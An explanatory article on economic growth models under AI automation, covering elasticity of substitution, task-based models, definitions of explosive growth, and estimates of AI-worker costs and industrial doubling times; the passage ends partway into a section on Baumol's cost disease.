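# Does AI-driven growth require automating all production, and how large could such an economy become?

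## What do growth models mean by automation, output and limits?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies its causes, mostly uses small mathematical models in which machines, workers and technology together determine output. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, predicted that machines would soon replace all human labour. That did not happen, and many economists have started to model its possible effects only in roughly the past decade. They disagree about whether fast growth requires machines to take over every kind of task, and about how large a heavily automated economy could become before something other than labour ran short.

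Output in these models usually means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. The global equivalent is gross world product. Growth rates can refer to total output or output per person, and the two are easy to confuse. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). That figure includes population growth, whereas the 2% a year that economists quote for the United States is growth per person.

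### Production functions and returns

A production function is a formula for how much output a given amount of inputs yields. It has the form Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. For example, if the formula is Y = √(K × L), then 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year.

Doubling both machines and workers doubles output to 200 units, which economists call constant returns to scale. They defend this assumption by imagining a copy of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, remark that doubling the earth, with all its workers and machines, would presumably double output. With 200 machines but still 100 workers, output is only 141. A third hundred machines adds 32 units and a fourth adds 27. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to one input, and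 it arises because each added machine leaves fewer workers per machine.

How quickly the returns diminish depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ%. At σ = 0, firms use the inputs in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. As σ grows very large, firms use whichever input is cheaper. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce one holds back output, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

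The usual formula for a constant σ, with equal weights on the two inputs, is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 1 it becomes the square-root formula above, which is a Cobb-Douglas function. If the workforce stays at 100 while machines are added, output differs greatly across the three cases.

| With 100 workers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 100 machines | 100 | 100 | 100 |
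| Output, 1,000 machines | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| Output, 10,000 machines | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Output, unlimited machines | 200 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| Labour share, 10,000 machines | 99% | 50% | 9% |

At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of machines a hundredfold almost doubles output, but no number of machines can fully double it. The same increase raises output tenfold at σ = 1 and thirtyfold at σ = 2.

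The bottom row of the table shows a factor share, the part of total income that goes to one input. The models assume competitive markets in which each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output. When σ is below 1, the price of an input that becomes plentiful falls so far that its share shrinks, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the scarce input. When σ is above 1, the plentiful input's share rises toward all of income.

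Workers can earn a high wage even when they receive a small share of output. In the σ = 2 column, the workers begin with half of 100 units, or 0.5 each, and end with 9% of 3,025 units, or about 2.75 each. Their pay rises more than fivefold, whereas with perfect substitutes the wage in this example would have stayed at 0.5.

Most evidence puts σ between capital and labour at or below 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take that as today's starting point, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Computers illustrate this complementarity. Their numbers have soared, yet Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, observed that the share of US GDP paid to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years because their price fell faster than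 their quantity rose. σ could change, and much of the debate about AI is over whether it would push σ above 1.

### Why growth has stayed near 2%

An economy can grow by accumulating machines or by finding new ideas. The table shows why rich countries could not have grown this much through machines alone. With a fixed workforce, output approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1. If σ equals 1, output has no ceiling, but growth from accumulation still slows towards zero.

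Ideas work differently because any number of people can use the same one at once. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who gave the San Francisco talk, noted that equipping a million workers with computers takes a million machines, whereas a single new idea can make all of them more productive. Growth models often treat such progress as labour-augmenting, which means that it has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose that better methods make every worker count for 2% more each year. A constant workforce of 100 then counts as 102 next year and about 104 the year after. If investment also raises the number of machines by 2% a year, both effective inputs grow at 2%, and by constant returns so does output. The ratio of machines to effective labour stays constant, and so do the factor shares. Inventors also have a reason to pursue this kind of progress, since investment can supply more machines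 but not more people, and economising on labour therefore usually pays them better.

That account fits the historical record well. *The Facts of Economic Growth* documents that GDP per person in the United States grew at a steady rate of about 2% a year, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. The economist Nicholas Kaldor included stable shares for capital and labour in his 1961 list of six regularities, which Jones and Romer later revisited.

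This steadiness is surprising because electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in those years, yet none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. One explanation is that ideas get harder to find. In the growth accounting of *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), research effort had to grow by 4.2% a year to yield 1.61% annual growth from ideas. Models built on this pattern, in which lasting growth needs ever more research input, are called semi-endogenous growth models. On this reading, each great invention kept the economy growing at 2% when growth would otherwise have slowed. AI might do the same, or it might supply the extra research effort that people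 no longer can, and the historical trend alone is not enough to tell which.

The US labour share has fallen since 2000, so a constant labour share describes the twentieth century better than the twenty-first. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 63.9% in early 2000 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947, as reported in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). It fell again in the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026) series. Most of the decline came before AI was in wide use, so it is poor evidence about AI.

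### Dividing work into tasks

Since a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, much of the literature has divided production into tasks so that models can represent gradual automation, which a production function with one kind of machine and one kind of worker cannot do. A task is a unit of work, such as tilling a field or checking an invoice, that a person or a machine may perform. Automation means that a machine takes over a task from people.

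Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give Zeira's model in its simplest form. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, and machines perform a share α of the tasks. Capital then earns a share α of income, and output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. Growth is divided by 1 − α because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes machines, and the machines raise output again. If g is 1.33% a year, output per person grows 2% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 4% when they do two thirds, and about 13% when they do nine tenths.

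Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, which should have raised both growth and the capital share, but for most of the twentieth century neither rose. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one explanation: research also creates new tasks, and if people take these up as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share of tasks stays constant. Aghion and his co-authors offered another, in which σ between tasks is below 1. Goods made by machines become cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on them, and the slow-improving work that remains comes to make up most of the economy. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In agriculture, for example, productivity has risen enormously while the sector's share of GDP has shrunk.

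Current versions combine both kinds of substitution. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, though one may be far more productive than the other. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so every task is essential. In their basic formula, if the economy had infinite amounts of every task except one, total output would equal the output of that one task. Jones calls tasks that limit output in this way "weak links", and others call them bottlenecks.

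Here σ denotes both the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the economy as a whole. The two differ because firms can respond to a higher wage by handing more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves. A σ of 0.5 between tasks therefore does not imply a σ of 0.5 between capital and labour.

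In the task view, automation also concentrates workers on the tasks that remain. If 100 workers are spread evenly over ten tasks and machines take over five, the number of workers on each remaining task rises from ten to twenty. With σ below 1 and plenty of machines, this concentration has the same effect as making every worker more productive. Automation can thus be a source of the labour-augmenting progress behind the 2% trend.

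### What machines can do and what firms would have them do

Full automation means that machines can perform every task at a finite cost. Whether firms would then use machines for every task is a separate question, as is whether output could grow fast before either happens. People who argue about "automating everything" are often not discussing the same one of these three issues.

In the Jones and Tonetti model, a firm gives a task to a machine only when the machine does it more cheaply than a worker would, so people may still do tasks that machines can do. If a robot could do everything a worker can but cost $800,000 a year, against a wage of $50,000, machines could do all the work in the economy but no firm would use them. Trammell and Korinek argue that this cannot last, because wages rise with growth while the cost of the robot need not. If wages grew 2% a year and the robot's price stayed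 constant, the robot would break even after about 140 years. If its price also fell by 10% a year, it would break even after 22 years. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the date depends almost entirely on the cost of machines, which can't be inferred from the possibility of full automation alone.

Some work can also stay with people because consumers prefer a human to do it. A phone can beat the world's best chess player, but, as Jones noted, chess has never been more popular, because spectators want to watch people play. People may also prefer humans for childcare, sport and religious services. A firm might leave such tasks to people even if machines cost nothing.

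Whether growth can speed up without complete automation depends largely on σ. If σ is below 1 and people keep a fixed share of tasks, labour becomes the scarce input and growth does not explode. Aghion and colleagues show that at σ = 1, for some values of the other parameters, output can become infinite in finite time with machines doing only half the tasks in production and half of those in research. Full automation does not guarantee fast growth either. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, partly because Carnot's theorem caps the efficiency of heat engines. If σ is below 1 and a process that improves this slowly is essential, it can hold back the whole economy even when machines do all the work.

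Economists' disagreements about AI reflect these distinctions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### How fast and how large

The limits on how fast an economy grows can be unrelated to the limits on how large it becomes. The time needed to build factories or run experiments slows output growth but does not imply that growth must ever stop. A fixed supply of land or energy may barely slow growth for decades and still cap the economy's final size. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that endless exponential growth is physically impossible, so they see models of runaway growth as describing how the economy might behave until land, energy or something else runs short.

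Economists also distinguish level effects from growth effects. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% takes about 19 years to raise output as much as an invention that lifts it by 20% at once, and after that it raises output by more.

Large level effects can look like growth effects while they are under way. The table shows how many years output takes to reach a given multiple of its current amount, calculated as the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate.

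| Growth per year | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 years | 233 years | 349 years |
| 10% | 24 years | 48 years | 72 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 18 years | 26 years |

If an economy grew by 30% a year for 18 years and then fell back to 2%, the temporary boom would be only a level effect, but it would leave the economy a hundred times larger. A lasting rise from 2% to 3% is a growth effect, yet the economy would take 156 years to grow a hundredfold. At a constant growth rate, each further factor of ten takes the same amount of time, so at 30% going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes less than nine more years. If growth is fast, a physical ceiling on output can therefore constrain the economy within a lifetime, even if that ceiling is far above current output.

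### Competing definitions of explosive growth

Writers on AI use "explosive growth" in at least two senses. Some set a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate and enough to double the economy every two to three years. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set a slightly lower bar of roughly 20–30% a year for "transformative AI".

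Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the threshold by requiring that output in a year exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disaster. An economy whose output fell from 100 to 60 and then rebounded to 84 in a year would have grown by 40% in that year, but would still be smaller than before the disaster.

Aghion and his co-authors distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. The second is a singularity in the mathematical sense. It can happen when each doubling of output takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes half a year and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Popular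 writers often use "singularity" for any sudden take-off driven by AI.

The two approaches can classify the same economy differently. Steady growth of 35% a year exceeds every numerical threshold, but it is neither Type I nor Type II because the rate never rises. Growth that started at 3% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year, indefinitely, would be a Type I explosion from the outset but would take 270 years to reach 30%.

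## How fast would an economy grow if machines could do all the work?

Growth from accumulating capital slows down mainly because investment can add machines but not workers. Full automation would remove that limit, because machines that could do everything workers do would add to the supply of labor as well as capital. Growth would then depend on how much of its output an economy reinvests and how much output a dollar of machinery yields in a year. Land, minerals and energy would eventually run short, but we ignore those limits for now.

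### Machines that build machines

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review starts from the extreme case, in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one machine produces. Since output can be machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose an economy starts with no machines and 100 workers who produce one unit each, each machine can build half a machine a year (A = 0.5), and 40% of output is invested. In the first year the economy adds 40 machines, which produce 20 extra units the year after. Output grows at 20% a year, which is the saving rate times A, rising from 100 to 120, then to 144 and 173. The workers still earn a total of 100 units, because nothing in the formula makes them more productive. After ten years output is 619 and the labour share is 16%, and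 after twenty years the share is below 3%.

Machines also wear out. If a fraction d of them fails each year, long-run growth is sA − d, where s is the saving rate and A is yearly output per dollar of capital. Full automation therefore doesn't produce fast growth by itself. On the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use, the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of yearly output in 2019, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital, and workers helped produce that output. If automated machinery did no better, an economy that saved 20% of its output and lost 5% of its capital to wear each year would grow by less than 1% a year. If A were 2, the same economy would grow by 35% a year.

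If A keeps rising, growth speeds up without limit. In the example, if A improved by 2% a year, growth would rise from 20% to 40% in 35 years. Output stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion and not a singularity. Investors would also have a strong reason to improve A, because saving labour is no longer the most profitable option once machines can replace workers.

Perfect substitution simplifies the arithmetic, but any σ above 1 gives a similar result. In the σ = 2 formula above, output per machine falls as the number of machines grows but never drops below a quarter of a unit, so accumulation can keep growth going. Wages stagnate with perfect substitutes and rise when σ is above 1 but finite, as in the earlier example. Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which wages fall, because some capital is robots that work alone, some is equipment that people use, and better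 robots draw capital away from the equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only when the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

Rapid growth starts in the industries that make machines, and in one special case it can spread to consumer goods without reducing labour's share of income. This happens if machines reproduce themselves but σ is exactly 1 in the making of consumer goods. If capital earns a third of income there, a machine stock that grows 30% a year makes consumption grow 10% a year, and the labour share stays at two thirds. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on that exact value of σ.

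### Would people save enough?

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have a reason to spend more now, which might leave too little investment to sustain growth, but a high return on machines also gives them a reason to save. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at the rate (r − δ)/η, where r is the return on investment, δ is people's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η = 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value they place on another unit to a quarter of what it was.

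In the AK model, the return r equals A if wear is negligible. For A = 0.5, δ = 2% and η = 2, the formula gives growth of 24% a year, which requires saving 48% of output. If A doubles, growth rises to 49% and the saving rate hardly changes. As A keeps rising, the saving rate tends towards 1/η. Binder (2026) puts estimates of η at about 1 to 2 in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could expand. This range implies that people would save at least half of output when returns are very high. US gross saving is a far smaller share of output today, but returns are also far lower.

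Trammell and Korinek show that falling saving stops the acceleration only if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer, which means people would have to become satiated. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this objection by asking who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that states in an arms race, or people trying to remake the world to fit an ideology, have no natural limit to what they want. Most of the output in these models is also new machinery, which nobody needs to consume in the year it appears. But someone must still want what the machinery will eventually make, and all the estimates of η come from people with today's incomes. The objection therefore seems weak for an economy three times richer than today's, but it is hard to dismiss for one a thousand times richer.

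Automation would also change who saves. Wage earners currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly off capital, so shifting income towards owners would tend to raise saving. But if most of the machines belong to retired people who want to spend their wealth, saving could fall. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the danger that automation destroys wages while workers' savings are still helping to pay for it. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers the cost of further automation. In the simple AK model, owners can maintain and expand the stock of machines without workers' savings when their saving rate times A exceeds d. If owners save 20% of their income and a tenth of the machines fail each year, A has to exceed 0.5.

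### Hanson's forecast

Hanson gave one of the first numerical answers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers can complement workers by doing different jobs, or replace them. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to prevent runaway growth. He assumed that population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

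While computers are too expensive to replace people, this economy grows 4.3% a year. Once replacing people becomes profitable, it grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, by about 29% a year, although people who own a constant share of the capital can still get richer. If people keep some jobs for themselves, so that human labour's exponent falls to 0.05 rather than zero, the doubling time is 27 months.

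Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. With a constant price, Hanson's formula gives growth of 2.9% before automation and 4.3% after it. In the AK model, by contrast, machines of unchanging quality can drive growth because returns to scale are constant. Hanson's assumption about returns is cautious, but he applies the price trend of computer chips to everything that replaces a worker, which would include a robot's motors and joints. He also presents a variant where technology improves with production experience, but its results are too sensitive to small changes in assumptions to be a good basis for a forecast. Cutting human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate.

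Hanson also cited an extrapolation of past world growth in which the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, with wide uncertainty. This has not happened, which is evidence against extrapolating growth trends. It is little evidence for or against the model, which assumes that machines replace workers.

### When wages make costly robots worth building

Trammell and Korinek's argument that rising wages eventually make costly robots pay also has a formal version, which follows Hanson and others and in which robots never improve. Firms divide their capital between equipment that people use and robots that replace them:

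Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here A is total factor productivity, z is the share of capital that firms hold as equipment, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when it takes the form of robots. A robot that does one worker's job thus costs 1/θ. At first z is 1 and firms build no robots. They start when capital per worker passes a threshold:

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

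If equipment earns a third of income (α = 1/3), robots become worth building once capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot. The United States has roughly $390,000 of capital per worker, so a robot that could do a worker's entire job would be worth building today at any price below about $780,000, if it lasted as long as other capital. A $10 million robot would be worth building only once capital per worker reached $5 million, which would take about 130 years at 2% annual growth.

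Beyond the threshold, the economy behaves like the AK model and the labour share starts to fall towards zero. Growth does not suddenly boom, because the return on capital is the same just after the threshold as just before it, about 10% a year on US figures. If the economy saves a fifth of its output, a 10% return adds only two percentage points to long-run growth, and depreciation could cancel that gain. Better technology raises the return, but if total factor productivity grows 1.3% a year, the return takes about 50 years to double. Growth of 30% a year within a lifetime would therefore require robots that cost far less than the threshold price.

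### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap the replacement would have to be. In their model σ is 1, labour earns 70% of income and technology stays constant. The economy invests both in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do one worker's job and cost c dollars. With the US economy of 2019 as the starting point and the best split of investment between the two, long-run growth before wear is approximately

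g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

For the economy to grow 30% a year, an AI worker can cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the economy saves. If it saves 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about that much. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gives 10¹⁵ operations per second as a best guess for the computation in a human brain. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023 and had a peak speed four times as high, but Erdil and Besiroglu counted only 40% of that peak. After rounding, this comes to $15,000 per brain. The brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is 10¹⁶, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth at the same saving rate is only 6%. They accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Their calculation also requires software that uses computation as efficiently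 as a brain does.

At 2026 prices, Binder puts the cost of a server with eight H100 chips at $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Running at 40% of peak speed, the server does as much computation as 12 brains, so the cost is about $35,000 per brain. This is higher than the 2023 figure because it includes the data centre, and because both calculations use the same chip and so omit the gains from newer ones. However, a person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760. Computing equivalent to one brain can therefore cover the hours of more than four workers, which lowers the cost to about $8,000 per worker.

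Physical work also needs robots, which Erdil and Besiroglu left out. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Neither can yet do a worker's whole job. Binder assumes that a capable robot would cost $30,000 in mass production and that, working around the clock, it would replace about four people. The table uses these costs in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.

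| What an AI worker includes | Cost per worker replaced | Growth, saving 20% | Growth, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only, 2023 estimate | $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Data centre, 2026 prices, one brain per worker | $35,000 | 17% | 33% |
| Data centre, 2026 prices, running around the clock | $8,000 | 47% | 94% |
| The same, plus a $30,000 robot | $15,500 | 29% | 59% |
| The same, plus a $100,000 robot | $33,000 | 17% | 35% |
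| Ten times the computing, plus a $100,000 robot | $105,000 | 8% | 15% |

With a cheap robot, the cost happens to return almost exactly to the 2023 figure. The rows with robots overstate the cost for office work, which would need only the computing. The formula also uses 2017 dollars, so inflation makes all the 2026 growth rates somewhat too low.

Wear has the opposite effect, and a larger one. If chips and robots last five years and other capital loses 5% a year, wear takes about 15 percentage points off every growth rate in the table. With the $15,500 worker, growth is then about 14% a year at a saving rate of 20%, and about 43% at a saving rate of 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that fast wear would require the higher saving rate, which some East Asian countries have reached. In this calculation, growth is several times faster than today's under most of these assumptions, but it reaches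 30% a year only with high saving or cheaper machines.

The formula also assumes that an economy can buy any number of AI workers without driving up their price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people with jobs in the United States. The growth rate therefore also depends on how fast the economy can build chips, robots and the power plants to run them.

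### How quickly factories can copy themselves

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, estimate how quickly an automated industrial base could double. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests that factories building only more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar argue that skilled AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that running plants day and night would more than offset the human labour costs that the comparison ignores.

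Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would earn $240,000. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the use of a factory, and an economy that doubled its robots every few months would have to keep building new factories in weeks. After adjusting for this and for cheaper cognitive labour in making the robots, the estimate is again about a year. Davidson and Hadshar are inconsistent about how long the first doublings would take, giving about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

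Binder's series has the most detailed estimate. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. It also uses official data on what buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. From these, Binder computes the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if the economy reinvested everything, a quantity that John von Neumann first studied. He then adds the costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times for plants that run their present hours and for plants that run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance.

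| Included in the calculation | Present hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Also delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also some output for consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth because they are a small part of the capital in such an economy. At ten times the assumed cost, the doubling time with present hours and full reinvestment rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The tables of most other rich countries give similar results, with doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany when labour is free.

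The US economy's capital is worth three and a half years of output, but much of it consists of houses, shops and offices, which would not need to expand in an economy growing as fast as possible. Such an economy could therefore double in little more than a year. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. The present economy would need time to switch to this mix. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, which is growth of 19% a year at first and 41% afterwards.

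These are rates of physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP because prices would change too much. They are also the rates that the industrial structure would allow if machines could do all the work it requires. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables cannot show whether governments would permit such a build-out or whether owners would choose machinery over consumption.

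Average figures for 398 industries can also hide a single product whose output is hard to expand. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced computer chips, whose supply chain is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by expanding the sector more. He added that he had not investigated the point in detail, and that computing costs a thousand times higher than he assumed could slow growth considerably for a while. But if factories cannot run without chips and extra spending cannot speed up chip production, chips would limit growth even if they were a small part of the capital required.

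### Delays in building

A factory that takes two years to build contributes nothing in the meantime, and the loss is greater when the rest of the economy is growing fast. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment approach the intended amount gradually. If growth without delays would be G, and 1/h is the typical delay in years, growth becomes

g = (h/2) × (√(1 + 4G/h) − 1)

| Growth without delays | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 5-year delay |
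|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| 60% | 42% | 31% | 26% |
| 100% | 62% | 43% | 36% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think the effect is small enough to ignore compared with the uncertainty about saving and the cost of AI. Even with delays, growth would be far above today's rate. But they also think delays of a few years are likely, and a three-year delay would put an economy that would otherwise just meet their 30% threshold well below it.

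Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment in an automated economy, reasoning that robot crews could work day and night. With a delay of two years for structures and none for equipment, an economy whose plants run day and night would double in 1.4 years instead of 0.9. Growth would therefore still be fast if construction were slow, although the input-output data cannot show how well robots would build.

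Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that a large economy can expand its capital quickly. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and had single years of about 15%. They argue that explosive growth would require only doubling the higher figure, with AI helping to build. China's growth shows that construction, power supply and heavy industry can grow together at several times the usual rate. But China was catching up, and could buy or copy machines that richer countries had already developed. A fully automated economy would also use known methods, at least in Binder's calculation, and it would not run short of workers as China eventually might. Even so, an economy growing 15% a year takes five years to double, and doubling every year has no precedent on a national scale.

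Individual products have grown faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. A single industry can grow this fast by drawing materials, machinery and skilled people from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

### Could output double in weeks?

All the doubling times so far assume present technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect them to shorten as robots get cheaper with experience. In most of the industries for which they found data, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and for the US economy as a whole after about three. If robots followed the economy-wide pattern, their growth rate would double with every three doublings of their number. Starting from one doubling a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all later ones together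 another year and a half. Growth would keep accelerating in this way until it reached physical limits.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate those limits by looking at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and build themselves from common materials. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines. The comparison shows that complex things can physically copy themselves quickly, but rats do not have to make steel, microchips and power stations. A replicator that supports an industrial economy must produce all of these, or produce the machines that do.

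The experience curves are weak evidence for such speeds as well. The only source for robots is an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar also calculate learning over an increase from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, which is about 30 doublings. Factories and power plants start from a much larger base. They estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which allows only 10 to 13 doublings. If costs halve every three to five doublings, a one-year doubling time would shorten to between two weeks and three months by the end of that growth. They admit that some kinds of capital might learn more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

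Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers an economy that would grow at rate *a* if new capital became productive immediately, but where new capital takes τ years to build. Its growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*g*τ). With a one-year delay, increasing *a* from 1 to 10 only about triples *g*, from 0.57 to 1.75. For output to double every week with a four-week delay, each dollar of plant would have to produce about 11 dollars of new plant a week, whereas present methods yield less than one dollar a year.

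Davidson and Hadshar also expect a boom before robots take over physical work, when AI systems direct human workers through cameras and headsets. They multiply a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs to get roughly ten times today's physical output. The first two factors overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because their people work well. According to Binder's evidence, a plant at the 90th percentile in a typical US manufacturing industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and only about a third of the variation between plants comes from factors that AI could plausibly improve, such as management and training. That suggests a gain of less than 20% from running every plant well, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume 200%.

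Binder finds that the economy could grow faster even without new inventions. Today's factories use expensive, durable equipment to save on labour, and they include offices and other facilities that only people need. If labour became cheap, firms could return to methods that use more labour and less capital. The US economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017 because it used less machinery per unit of output. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months if the economy reinvests everything.

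## How much richer can partial automation make an economy?

Machines may make some kinds of work almost free long before they can do every kind. The result would be a one-time rise in output (a level effect). Its size depends on how much of the economy the cheap tasks cover, how easily tasks can substitute for one another (the elasticity σ), and what happens to the workers and equipment that the cheap tasks no longer need. Two published formulas can give answers that differ tenfold solely because they treat this last factor differently.

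### Baumol's cost disease

Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when he wrote it, yet musicians now earn far more. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* recounts William Baumol and William Bowen's explanation. A quartet competes for its cellist with employers such as semiconductor companies, so it has to raise wages when they do. Since it plays no more music per hour than before, its concerts become more expensive. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended the idea to a whole economy. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* summarises the model, in which labour productivity grows faster in a "progressive" sector than in a "non-progressive" one.

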